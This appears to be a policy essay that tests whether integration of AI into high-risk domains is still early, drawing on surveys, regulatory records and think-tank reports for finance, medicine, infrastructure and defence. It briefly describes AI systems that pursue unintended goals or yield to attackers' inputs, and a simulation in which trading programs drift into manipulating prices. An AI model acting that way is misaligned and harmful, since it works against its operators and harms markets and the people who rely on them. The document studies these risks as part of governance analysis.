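# The early opportunity for government and industry to shape AI in high-risk domains

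## The claim and the five premises behind it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is entering sectors such as defence, medicine, finance and electricity, where a failure can kill many people or cut off an essential service. Some people in AI policy argue that government and industry should settle how these sectors use AI soon, before the sectors come to depend on it. The early opportunity is the period in which institutions can still change AI's design and use in a sector with modest effort and expense. People disagree about how long this period lasts and whether anyone can make good use of it.

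The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Catalyzing Crisis* in June 2024. The report, which Bill Drexel and Caleb Withers wrote for people who work on national security, is mainly a guide to the catastrophes that AI might cause. It makes the claim about timing in its summary and again in its introduction. Drexel and Withers wrote that AI's integration into high-risk domains was "largely still in its nascent forms". They meant especially the more powerful systems built with deep learning, the method of training large neural networks on data that took off around 2011. They wrote that such systems did not yet significantly change the existing risk of catastrophe in any one domain, or at least not obviously.

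CNAS thought anxious Americans should find this reassuring, because it left government and industry room to guide the technology away from the worst threats. But it also warned that serious risks might arrive in the years ahead, "some perhaps soon", and that officials would have to keep watching for them while the United States continued to pursue AI's benefits.

CNAS ranked crises by the state response they require. An emergency calls for a local response and a disaster for a regional one. A catastrophe requires the highest level of state response, and at first the state either cannot manage it or manages it badly, with large losses of life or economic vitality. An existential event would overwhelm every state and end in the irreversible collapse of civilisation or in human extinction. Drexel and Withers concentrated on catastrophes because they considered them less speculative and nearer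 in time. Their examples were biological weapons made with AI's help, a financial meltdown set off by AI trading, and an accidental exchange of weapons that begins in an AI-enabled command system.

### What shapes the risk, and what CNAS recommended

Which catastrophes are likeliest depends on how people build AI into each domain, so CNAS did not try to predict them. It described four dimensions of AI safety instead:

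- New capabilities: AI may give people dangerous abilities that they lacked before, including some that its developers did not plan or have not yet noticed.
- Technical safety challenges: a system may pursue a goal other than the intended one, break down in unfamiliar conditions or yield to an attacker's inputs, and its operators may be unable to find out why.
- Integration into complex systems: a tool that works well alone can still disrupt an organisation whose staff trust it too much, lose their own skills, or run processes so tightly linked that one error spreads quickly.
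- Conditions of development: competition between companies and between countries, weak safety cultures and low spending on safety research all affect how safe a tool is when it reaches its users.

Drexel and Withers expected most catastrophes to come from several of these problems at once. They also thought an AI catastrophe was disproportionately likely to begin in China, because of the Communist Party's push to speed up AI development, its record in crises and its censorship of news about accidents.

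The claim about timing fits some of these dimensions better than others. A power company cannot over-trust an AI system it has not installed, so low integration does mean low risk of that kind. But someone who wants help with a biological weapon needs only access to a general-purpose model, an AI model that people can put to many uses its developer did not choose, even if no hospital or laboratory has adopted one. Misuse risk already looks different than it did in 2024. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, reported that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025, after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. It also reported growing evidence of attackers using AI in real cyberattacks. So low integration does not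 guarantee low catastrophic risk, although CNAS presented the two together. The case for an early opportunity rests on the low integration.

CNAS made five recommendations. Companies, officials and journalists should distinguish clearly between catastrophic and existential risks. The departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security, along with other agencies, should study what happens when AI enters domains such as biosecurity, finance, nuclear command and critical infrastructure, building on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Policymakers should support better testing of foundation models, the large models that developers use to build many applications. The government should prepare for AI catastrophes abroad that might reach the United States. The United States and its allies should set up international measures, for instance by extending their work on norms for autonomous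 weapons and for AI in nuclear command.

These modest proposals ask agencies to study, test and plan, and none would directly oblige a bank or a hospital to do anything. The Trump administration took office in January 2025, and by that June *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) described the executive order as rescinded. Withers returned to the subject that November with two co-authors in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers, 2025), fitting their advice to an administration that favours light regulation. They wanted Congress to fund the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that evaluates AI models, and officials to have a plan ready for compulsory testing and information-sharing in case voluntary arrangements failed.

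### The terms of the argument

A high-risk domain is a sector where a failure can kill many people or disable an essential service. CNAS (2024), in the announcement of its report, named biosecurity, cybersecurity, military systems and critical infrastructure. Medicine, water and aviation also qualify. Such a failure need not be a catastrophe by CNAS's definition. For example, a fault in a widely used medical device could kill many patients without straining the state.

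Integration is how much a sector depends on AI, measured by breadth of use, delegated authority (an AI system's power to act without a person approving each action) and ease of removal.

Four more terms describe what institutions can do about it, illustrated here with a program that suggests drug doses. A standard is an agreed written specification of how to build, test or run a system, such as how to check the program's arithmetic for children's doses. Standards are voluntary unless a law, a regulator or a contract requires them. A testing expectation is the evidence a regulator, buyer or insurer expects to see about a system before and during use, for example trial results from hospitals like the one that is buying. A safety practice is something people do routinely to prevent or limit harm, such as having a pharmacist review every unusual dose. For high-risk uses such as military decision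 support, the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* calls for practices that include independent review, audit logs and tests of how people work with the system. A lever is a means by which an institution changes what developers or operators do, such as the hospital's licence, the purchase contract or the prospect of a lawsuit.

### Three meanings of "nascent"

"Nascent" integration can mean that few organisations use AI, that those using it delegate little authority to it, or that they could easily remove it. A sector may be early on one of these three measures and late on another.

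If every doctor in a hospital consults a chatbot about diagnoses and doses but none lets it prescribe, its breadth of use is very high. Its delegated authority is close to nil, because a doctor still decides on every prescription. Neither measure shows how easy the chatbot would be to remove. Removal would be easy if the doctors could go back to their reference books tomorrow, but hard if the hospital had cut its staff on the assumption that each doctor now sees more patients.

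American law keeps hospitals close to this arrangement. Perrone explained in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) that state and federal laws limit prescribing to licensed medical professionals. Perrone described an exception in Utah, where officials may waive laws for promising AI products. Since January 2026, a chatbot called Doctronic has handled requests there to renew existing prescriptions. It confirms the patient's identity, asks about medical history and checks a national pharmacy database. It then either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or refers the patient to a doctor.

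In the first phase, human doctors reviewed every renewal order, but in July 2026 the company expected to end that review soon. Ending it would give the chatbot real authority over renewals even if no more patients or doctors used it, so a survey of how many clinics use AI would not detect the change. Use was also spreading. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reported that by October four companies were running pilots in the state and two large health systems had signed on.

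A regulator can set conditions for adopting AI while few organisations use it. Once nearly everyone uses it but a person still approves each action, it is too late for those conditions, but the regulator can still decide what an AI system must demonstrate before it may act alone. Surveys show that AI is already common in several high-risk domains, so much of the case for an early opportunity now depends on how much authority has been delegated to AI and how easily it can be removed.

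The authority delegated to AI systems may not stay low. In CNAS's *Off Target* (2026), a working paper on national security, Withers and two co-authors observed that organisations generally restrict what AI systems can access and do. Systems that analyse intelligence can access only some of the data, and systems that help plan operations cannot carry them out. They saw growing pressure to relax these limits as models improve, because a more capable system is more useful with wider access. The New Lines Institute (2026) argued that even the most capable models were too unreliable to work unsupervised where a failure would harm people or their surroundings. If unreliability is the only reason to limit authority, the restraint will weaken as models improve, and AI systems could gain authority before anyone has settled on safeguards.

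### The argument in five steps

CNAS stated the starting point, that integration is early, and moved quickly to the conclusion that government and industry can steer. Several assumptions lie between the two. Written out, the argument needs five premises:

1. Integration of AI into high-risk domains is early.
2. Changing how a sector builds and uses AI costs less now than it will later.
3. Acting before the harms are known is better than waiting to learn more.
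4. Experts already know enough to write requirements that reduce risk.
5. Governments and firms hold levers that would make those requirements bind.

The premise about cost makes the claim urgent. If a hospital or a grid operator could replace its AI systems in ten years as cheaply as today, nobody would need to hurry. Bommasani and colleagues defended this premise with the history of the internet, whose designers wrote its early protocols for a small community of people who trusted one another, leaving security weaknesses that outlasted that community. They concluded that "policy windows do not remain open indefinitely", and did not rely on CNAS's claim about high-risk domains to do so.

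A technology is easy to change early on, but that does not settle whether to act then, because its harms are not yet known. David Collingridge called attention to this control dilemma: once the harms are known, the technology is hard to change. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar "evidence dilemma", in which early action can entrench measures that do not work and delay can leave society exposed. Egan and colleagues favored acting early, arguing that for many AI risks a wait-and-see policy would be "woefully inadequate" because safeguards take time to develop. They conceded that most early proposals for regulation would rest on projections rather than robust evidence.

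The premise about knowledge is separate because a person can accept all this and still not know what to require. Suppose a regulator requires every dosing program to pass an examination, but the results are a poor predictor of errors on the ward. The regulator has acted early and with little difficulty, but has given doctors a reason to check less carefully.

The premise about levers holds only if some institution has the power to act and is willing to use it. Each condition failed in Utah. Members of the state's medical licensing board learned of the Doctronic pilot from the news, according to Perrone, and when eleven of them asked the state to halt it in March, their chair recalled, they were told in effect that they had no say. The federal Food and Drug Administration is supposed to oversee AI that directly affects medical care, but it has signalled that it will mostly not intervene. In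 defence, by contrast, the government is using its position as a customer. The defence authorisation act for 2026 requires US intelligence agencies to set testing standards that apply before they acquire AI models.

Each premise can also fail on its own, with different consequences. If experts do not yet know enough to write good requirements, a government could still learn what to require by making operators report failures. Without the levers to enforce them, even good requirements are only advisory. The argument may also hold for nuclear command but fail for banking, because breadth, authority, cost and legal powers differ between sectors.

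### Facts and judgements

Three of the premises are factual. Researchers can count users and find out what AI systems are allowed to do on their own. They can also estimate what it costs to change or remove a system, and lawyers can establish which powers an agency has. The premise about knowledge is mostly factual, since a requirement either lowers the rate of harm or does not, though people may disagree about how large a reduction justifies the expense.

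Whether acting is better than waiting depends partly on facts, such as how soon evidence will arrive, and partly on how much risk people will accept and which mistake they would rather make. The Department of Defense made the opposite choice from Egan and colleagues in its January 2026 AI strategy, quoted by CNAS, judging that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means that a system pursues the objectives its makers intended. More data on how models behave would inform that choice, but governments and voters have to decide how much weight to give to falling behind a rival.

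A survey of American national security professionals measured the two elements separately. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that 40% of respondents saw at least a 5% chance of AI causing a catastrophe by 2050, defined as one that kills at least 10 million people. It also reports that 61% said the probability of an AI catastrophe was at or above the threshold they would set for continuing to pursue American leadership in AI. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them put the chance below 5% and still judged that it had reached their threshold.

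## How far AI has entered finance, medicine and infrastructure

Whether integration is still early depends partly on how widely AI is used, and some sectors have better data on this than others. British regulators have surveyed financial firms about AI four times since 2019. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a list of medical devices that contain AI. For electricity and water, this section relies more on the judgement of security specialists than on surveys.

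### Finance

Finance is the best-measured case. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) is the latest in a series of British surveys that the Bank runs with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat customers and markets. Participation was voluntary, and firms had until 31 July to answer, according to *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026), a note on the website of the law firm Burges Salmon. The regulators released the results on 26 October. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), a news report from the next day, gives the number of respondents as 196. Only 105 of them completed the full survey, which contained the detailed questions on AI agents (systems that plan a task and carry out the steps themselves, using other software). One percentage point on those questions is about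 one firm, and all the answers are self-reported.

Of all respondents, 86% used AI, compared with 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022, though the regulators warned that the respondents and the survey's scope had changed. Among firms that completed the full survey, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year.

These firms are not typical of the industry. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites a broader official survey from early 2025, in which only 21% of firms in finance and real estate had adopted AI. Across the whole economy, larger firms were more than twice as likely as smaller ones to have adopted it, which probably explains much of the gap between that figure and the Bank's higher one. Large firms matter more to the risk of catastrophe, since a small mortgage broker cannot bring down a payment system. The Bank's figure is therefore the better guide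 to the part of finance where a failure would be dangerous. Use is uneven even within the Bank's sample. Wraight (2026) reported in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* that ten firms ran 43% of all the AI systems, while almost half of firms had ten or fewer systems.

The kind of AI in use has changed too. CNAS was writing mainly about deep learning, but in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), which had 118 respondents, the most common type of model was gradient boosting, an older method that combines many small decision trees, with 32% of uses. Transformers, the design behind large language models, came second with 10%, and the Bank classed 17% of uses as foundation models. So CNAS's description fitted British finance fairly well in 2024, when firms had plenty of AI but not much of the most powerful sort.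 By 2026 generative AI made up 56% of reported systems. "Generative AI" and "foundation models" are not quite the same category, but the change of label is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

Much of the new AI does minor work. Firms rated about 7% of their systems as highly material, down from 16% in 2024. A system's materiality is its importance to the firm, judged by such things as how many customers it affects and what it could do to the firm's solvency. Wraight also reported that the absolute number of highly material systems had risen. For both to be true, the total number of systems must have more than doubled (16 divided by 7 is about 2.3), while the number of responding firms grew by two-thirds. Minor uses have clearly multiplied faster than important ones, but it is less clear whether the typical firm has more important uses than it did in 2024, because a larger sample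 would raise the number of highly material systems anyway.

About two of the 105 firms (2%) had broadly autonomous agents, which can start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time. Most news reports highlighted this figure. According to DIGIT, 80% of firms used agents to support people's decisions, 46% had agents that execute actions within predefined rules, and 22% had agents that need a person's approval for certain actions only. Firms could report more than one kind of agent.

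The 46% deserves more attention than the 2%. If a bank lets an agent block a customer's card whenever a payment meets conditions that a person wrote, the agent holds delegated authority, because nobody approves each block. On this reading, nearly half of the firms had already let agents act alone in some part of their business. The percentage doesn't measure how much authority those agents held, which depends on how narrow the conditions were.

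They were much more cautious about the actions that could do the most damage. No more than 9% expected to use agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers, even counting plans for the following year. *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a summary of a *Financial Times* article by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, names JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater among the institutions that do not let AI decide trades.

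The 2024 survey also contains a figure of 2%, but the two figures do not show whether autonomy rose or fell, because they measure different things. In 2024 the Bank of England found that 2% of AI uses made fully autonomous decisions, whereas in 2026 it counted firms. If 100 firms had ten AI systems each, 20 fully autonomous systems would be 2% of the total, and they could belong to two firms or to twenty. The 2024 figure also covered every kind of AI, including simple models that sort transactions, while the 2026 figure covers only agents.

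The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) surveyed 352 financial firms, 146 AI vendors and 130 regulators between October 2025 and January 2026. Of the firms, 81% were adopting AI at some level, pilots included, and 52% were adopting agents. More than half of the firms adopting agents were still running pilots, and 23% of all firms were using agents at a more mature stage. Only 14% of firms regarded AI as transformational for their strategy.

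These results are lower than the British ones, possibly because the Cambridge fieldwork ended about six months before the British survey closed. The mix of firms may also explain some of the difference, since more than a third had 50 employees or fewer, and 203 of the 352 were fintechs (young technology-based companies) rather than established banks or insurers. The researchers acknowledged that firms interested in AI may have been more likely to respond, so even the lower figures could be too high for the industry as a whole.

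The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance also described how oversight can weaken unintentionally. Software engineering was the industry's most mature use of AI, with 42% of firms reporting full deployment. AI now produces so much code so quickly that manual review is becoming less effective. A bank's rules may still require an engineer to approve every change, but someone with several hundred changes to read will approve some without checking them closely. A survey of whether humans approve each action would still record this bank as keeping full control. In the Centre's findings, 55% of firms listed loss of human oversight as a top risk.

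The evidence on how easily AI could be removed is indirect. Outside suppliers provided 39% of all AI systems in the 2026 British survey and 53% of the highly material ones, up from 35% two years before. Wraight reported that 24% of respondents claimed deep knowledge of the systems they buy, compared with 77% for those they build, and that 81% relied on the vendor's assurances and on contracts. The three largest providers of cloud and computing services accounted for 79% of the relationships that firms reported. Dependence on critical suppliers was a high or severe concern for 40% of respondents, and 63% expected it to be one within one to three years.

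A firm can cancel a supplier's contract more easily than it can write off a system its own staff spent years building, so buying AI from a supplier does not by itself make it hard to remove. The Cambridge figures suggest that many firms could change supplier fairly easily. OpenAI's models were in use at 76% of the firms, Google's at 57%, Anthropic's at 35% and DeepSeek's at 15%. These shares total 183%, so the average firm used nearly two of the four. More than half of the firms spent less than $100,000 a year on AI, which is not a large investment to abandon.

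But being able to switch models does not mean a firm can do without AI. If large language models shared a weakness, a second supplier would not help. A firm that does not understand a system in depth may also be unable to predict what else will stop working when it switches the system off.

Counting firms one at a time also misses how they might fail together. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the financial system as a whole, took this up in November in the Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026). The committee concluded that advances in AI, notably in agents, were making cyber and operational risks more prominent and tying institutions more closely together through common technologies and providers. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) adds that the committee examined what could happen when many agents respond to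 similar information, and warned that they could amplify market swings and shortages of ready cash. A simulation at the Wharton business school, which 凤凰网 also describes, found that trading programs could drift into manipulating prices by reacting to one another, without communicating. So the system's exposure could grow considerably while each bank's use of agents still looked modest. For now, firms' reluctance to let agents trade limits that danger.

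### Medicine

The FDA's list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries after its update of 4 September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a software vendor's guide. Radiology devices make up 76% of them. The FDA cautions that the list is not comprehensive. Its staff find devices mainly by searching authorisation summaries for AI-related terms, so they could miss a device whose maker described it in other words.

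Most of these devices work with images. *How AI is used in FDA-authorized medical devices* (Singh, Bapna and colleagues, 2025) classified 1,016 authorisations and found that the most common application was quantitative image analysis, such as measuring a structure on a scan, though its share had declined recently. A July 2026 study of the whole list to the end of 2025, reported in AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*, found rapid growth in specialties that depend on images and little in many others that do a large part of American clinical work. The pace of authorisations has since levelled off. *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026), a tally by the consultancy Innolitics, counted 86 new authorisations in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 81 in the first quarter and 91 in the second quarter of 2025.

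These counts are a weak measure of how widely AI is used, because a device gets one entry whether a single clinic uses it or a thousand hospitals do. They are an even weaker measure of how much authority AI has. A program that measures a tumour leaves the diagnosis and treatment to a doctor, whereas LumineticsCore, which IntuitionLabs lists among the landmark clearances, checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and gives a result without a specialist reading them. The FDA first authorised it in 2018, so some medical authority has been delegated to AI for several years, though in this case only to check for one eye disease.

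At least one authorised medical device uses a large language model. According to Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), the FDA cleared UpDoc V1.0, prescription software that helps adults manage their insulin, on 23 December 2025. Its developer announced the clearance six months later and called UpDoc the first medical software with a language model that talks to patients. McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026), a law firm's commentary, attributes that description to the company without endorsing it.

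UpDoc shows how a developer can use a language model without giving it authority over dosing. According to an IntuitionLabs article that draws on the FDA's decision summary for the clearance, the software's conversational agent records the patient's blood glucose, meals, symptoms and adherence to treatment, while a separate part carries out dosing instructions that a physician has defined. The physician does not have to approve each dose, but the language model does not choose it either. This is the medical counterpart of the banks' rule-bound agents. The model still poses some risk, since a wrongly recorded glucose reading could lead to a wrong dose if the dosing part relies on it. UpDoc is also new to hospitals, and its early sites include pilots at the Cleveland Clinic and at UCSF Health in San Francisco.

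Other generative devices are at an earlier stage. *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation* (Hall, 2026) described Cognita CXR, a model that makes an initial assessment of chest X-rays. The designation promises a developer closer attention from the FDA during review but does not permit sale. The FDA has not settled how it will judge such products. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reported that the agency was still asking for comments on an approach in August 2026.

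Cognita also shows why a hospital might find a tool hard to give up. Preliminary data suggested that it made reading X-rays 18% more efficient. If that means radiologists read 18% more X-rays an hour, a department could do the same work with about 15% fewer radiologist hours. If the department cut its staff to match, it would need to hire before it could stop using the tool.

Makers are evidently still altering their devices after clearance. Of the authorisations that Innolitics counted for the second quarter, twelve were for modifications to existing products, such as changes to where the software runs, what it reports and which patients it covers. The FDA therefore sees at least some of these changes before they reach patients.

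The FDA's list covers only products that the agency has authorised, so it does not capture a doctor typing a patient's symptoms into a general-purpose chatbot. Services that deal with patients directly can also spread much faster than hospital equipment. HSToday's *Agentic AI Expands Critical Infrastructure Attack Surface Beyond Governance* describes how Amazon extended its Health AI agent to more than 200 million members of its Prime subscription service. The agent interprets laboratory results, manages appointments and supports prescriptions, without a clinician taking part in every routine exchange. All of these members can use the agent, but the number who do could be far smaller. Even so, Amazon's expansion and Utah's pilots of automatic prescription renewal suggest that authority is passing to AI sooner in routine patient services than in radiology, where most of the authorised devices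 are.

### Power, water and other infrastructure

In a power station or waterworks, whether AI systems advise staff or control equipment matters more than how many there are. Programs that forecast electricity demand or search a nuclear plant's maintenance manuals give advice. An engineer reads the forecast, for example, and decides which generators to run. A program that opens a valve or moves a control rod controls equipment, and its errors may have physical effects before anyone notices. Some arrangements fall in between. Software may propose a new pressure for a water main that takes effect after five minutes unless an operator objects, and whether that counts as advice depends on whether the operator is actually watching.

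Machines in these industries have long acted without human approval. Protective relays, for example, disconnect a faulty power line in a fraction of a second, too fast for a person to approve. But engineers can specify exactly when a relay will act and test it against that specification. A model that learned its behaviour from data is much harder to check this way, so giving it the same authority is a bigger step.

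Adoption appears to have advanced since CNAS wrote. In October 2024, *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described operators as seeking to integrate new AI systems. In July 2025 the federal AI Action Plan directed infrastructure providers to build AI into their daily operations, as American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) recounts. With that directive, government steered the sector towards faster adoption.

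The fullest argument that safeguards have fallen behind is *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), published on 3 December 2026 by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. Drawing on a year of research into AI and American infrastructure, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky wrote that AI was becoming essential to managing the energy grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks, and that few guardrails had emerged. AI also depends on infrastructure, because data centres need power, water and telecommunications. They compared the moment to the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, and noted that those utilities have struggled with cyber threats ever since. They considered the stakes higher for infrastructure than for banking, because a faulty model at a bank may send someone a needless fraud alert, whereas a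 faulty control system at a utility could cut off electricity or water.

That contrast is a little unfair to finance, given the Bank of England's fears about agents that react to one another. But for utilities, it rightly focuses on whether AI has reached the control system. AI described as "essential to managing" a grid could be a forecast that engineers rely on every morning or software that switches the lines itself.

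Larry Clinton, president of the Internet Security Alliance, summarised reviews by chief information security officers in defence, energy, health, finance and information technology during the summer of 2026. All five groups found that AI adoption was moving faster than governance, even at the best-equipped organisations. They also agreed that agents pose a different problem from earlier AI because they plan and carry out actions themselves, using their own credentials and connections to other systems, whereas older systems produced an output for a person to act on.

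The five groups prepared their reviews separately, which makes their agreement more impressive. However, the alliance then used AI tools to find the common points, and the resulting summary may hide differences. The groups' interests also play some part, since security officers see the failures and seldom the gains, and all five sectors said they preferred incentives to uniform mandates. Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, made much the same complaint about industrial plants, saying that adoption was moving faster than security monitoring. Lee heads Dragos, which sells such monitoring.

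The British survey is a rough numerical check on the claim, though it covers a different industry, finance. DIGIT reported that 94% of firms in the full survey had company-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring, tests for data leakage or periodic reviews of their systems. Finance has strict supervisors and large compliance departments, so if half of its firms do not monitor AI continuously, a mid-sized water company probably does no better. Clinton's summary names mid-sized utilities among the organisations that cannot carry the burden alone.

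The difficulty of removing AI from infrastructure depends partly on whether operators can safely switch it off in an emergency. Clinton reported that where operations are physical, isolating a compromised component often means interrupting the service. An operator might be able to replace an AI system over two years at a reasonable cost but have no safe way to shut it down immediately. Operators can also come to depend on AI through their suppliers, and a utility might have AI in its control room without knowing it. ARI (2026), an advocacy group that wants the president to designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector, pointed out that only a handful of companies build the foundation models on which other sectors depend, so a vulnerability in one model can spread through the software built on it.

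Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to become harder to remove as it gradually displaces human workers, leaving fewer chances for people to intervene in real time or reverse course. Their remedies adapt established practice for bringing advanced digital technology into critical systems, and aim for resilience, the ability to keep a service running or restore it when a part fails. They urge federal and state governments and businesses to act now, before it becomes "difficult and prohibitively costly to reverse course or fix problems". They also argue that AI investment has enough momentum to withstand any slowdown the safeguards cause.

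The history of utilities and the internet gives stronger support to the worry that delay will raise the cost of securing AI than to the worry that it will become too late to do so. Utilities that connected before securing their systems have had decades of trouble, but they have kept improving their defences throughout, at greater expense than if they had secured the systems first.

### Which meanings of "nascent" still hold

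AI is already widely used in finance, at least among the larger British firms. Most firms have not yet given it authority over trades and payments, so a regulator could still set conditions before they do. Firms already let AI act within predefined rules, so it is too late to set conditions beforehand, and the useful question is how wide those rules may be. Removing AI looks feasible for many small firms, but doubtful for large ones whose most important systems come from suppliers they do not understand well.

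In medicine, AI adoption varies by type of product. Imaging software is well established in its own specialty but has spread little beyond it. Few devices built on language models exist, their authority is narrow, and hospitals have barely begun to rely on them. This early stage most closely matches what CNAS described in 2024. Services that deal with patients directly have more authority, and they can reach many more people before anyone has measured the results.

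The extent of AI use is least certain in infrastructure. Pendleton and colleagues describe infrastructure sectors as relying increasingly on AI for their core operations, which suggests that its use is becoming too widespread to call early. The most useful figure would be the share of operators whose AI can move equipment without a person's approval, broken down by industry, since a national total would combine nuclear plants with bus companies.

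CNAS and Pendleton and colleagues both concluded that there was still time to act. CNAS saw room to steer because little integration had happened, while Pendleton and colleagues urged haste in their Carnegie paper because so much was happening. The evidence from these sectors supports a narrower version of CNAS's premise. AI has spread widely, but its authority over the most dangerous actions remains limited, most clearly in finance.

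How long institutions can still change course depends on how easily they can remove AI, which is the hardest of the three measures to observe from outside. One practical test would be to ask each organisation how long it could keep its essential services running with its AI switched off. British banks should be able to answer for the systems they buy because, as Wraight noted, they remain responsible for contingency planning when they rely on outside suppliers.

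## Military systems and nuclear command

An AI failure in defence could start or widen a war, and outsiders know less about how militaries use AI than about its use in finance or medicine. Nobody surveys armies about their use of AI the way the Bank of England surveys banks. The public evidence comes mostly from court rulings, policy papers, officials' remarks and campaigners. It shows that a system exists more often than it shows how much commanders rely on it.

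The evidence also differs among general-purpose models that staff use for analysis and planning, weapons that can select and strike targets on their own, and the command systems leaders would use to order a nuclear attack.

### How far AI has entered defence

A lawsuit provides firm evidence of a general-purpose model inside US defence systems. In March 2026 the Pentagon decided to exclude Anthropic's model, Claude, and Anthropic went to court. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the appeal court's opinion, quotes the judges on the "continued integration of Claude into the Department's information systems", whether by the Department or its contractors. On 6 March the Department's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products "as soon as practical", and within 180 days.

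That deadline is one of the few figures that indicate how easily a model can be removed. Officials evidently thought they could remove one supplier's model within six months, but not immediately. As with the banks, being able to change suppliers does not mean that the Pentagon could manage without any such model.

The Pentagon wants much more AI in military headquarters. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, a policy memo from 2025 or later, describes tools that Scale AI is developing with the Pentagon, Microsoft and the arms maker Anduril for the American commands in the Indo-Pacific and Europe. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has told the Army to bring AI into command and control at its theatre, corps and division headquarters by 2027. The memo also reports that the value of federal AI contracts rose by over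 1,200% between 2022 and 2023, mainly because of defence spending. This growth came before CNAS called integration nascent in 2024, but a contract can precede a working system by years.

AI planning tools have no authority to carry out operations, as Withers and his co-authors observed, but support for targeting is harder to classify. A program that ranks possible targets cannot fire, but an officer who approves fifty of its suggestions an hour has 72 seconds for each and may add little beyond formal approval. Josh Wallin's *Safe and Effective* (CNAS, 2025) cited reports that Israel used AI for targeting in Gaza and that basic autonomy guided drones in Ukraine.

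Weapons that strike without a person's decision are still uncommon. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported activists' view that drones able to strike independently had appeared in select instances in conflict zones but had not been widely deployed. Activists have reason to emphasise the spread of these weapons, so "select instances" is probably not an understatement. Defensive weapons are an older exception. CNAS's *The U.S. and China Need Ground Rules for AI Dangers* (2022) noted that shipboard defence systems did not require a human decision, even though they might play a part in a naval confrontation.

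The same article reported that nuclear command systems in both the United States and China still required one. The Edge Singapore reported that Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said in November 2024 that neither country was about to hand control of its nuclear weapons to AI.

Those assurances concern the decision to launch, but a president who keeps that decision can still depend on AI for the information behind it. If software classifies a sensor reading as a missile attack and the president has only minutes to respond, the president formally makes the choice but has little to base it on besides the software's output. As CNAS pointed out, human judgement narrowly kept some of the most dangerous false warnings of the Cold War from escalating. An officer needs some independent reason to doubt an alarm, and AI in early warning could remove that reason even if it has no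 authority to launch.

The premise that integration is early therefore holds best for nuclear launch and fairly well for autonomous weapons, at least outside ship defence. It is weaker for general-purpose models, which the Pentagon and its contractors had already built into their systems by early 2026. Government and industry can still shape what these models may do without approval and how officials test them before use.

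### Who tests military AI, and when

Several groups share responsibility for testing. Contractors design a system and try it out, while a program office manages the purchase and oversees them. Test and evaluation specialists then examine the system in simulations and live trials. The operators who will use it should have a say throughout. Wallin argued that no single group could make such systems safe, and that many of the problems begin well before the formal trials.

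Wallin warned of "hidden AI", components that use AI without testers or users knowing. Suppose a contractor delivers a radar whose software uses a neural network to filter out birds. Testers who think it is an ordinary radar may never try it in weather that was missing from the network's training data. Wallin wanted contracts to require suppliers to disclose which parts of a system use AI techniques that raise new concerns. He also wanted the Pentagon to identify such systems by their characteristics, because a broad definition of AI would include old, well-understood software and because suppliers' own reports are not a sound basis for oversight.

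The Pentagon's policy on responsible AI also sets out principles, such as "equitability", that testers cannot measure directly in a drone. Someone first has to define a numerical standard, such as the largest acceptable difference in error rates between two groups of people. Even then, a component's technical score may not predict how the whole system performs on a mission. Wallin therefore recommended that program offices keep revising their measures with testers and operators. He also called for shared, validated simulation tools, so that each project would not have to build its own.

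The Federation of American Scientists' memo focuses on benchmarks, which are standard tasks and scores for comparing models. It says the Pentagon lacks standardised, enforceable safety benchmarks for AI, particularly for open-ended uses, and that its evaluations are largely improvised or led by vendors. The Pentagon's main effort was a pilot with Scale AI that began in February 2024. Scale AI therefore helps design the Pentagon's tests while also developing tools for its regional commands. This is a good reason for the Pentagon to do more of the testing itself, as the memo recommends, although it does not mean that Scale AI evaluates its own products.

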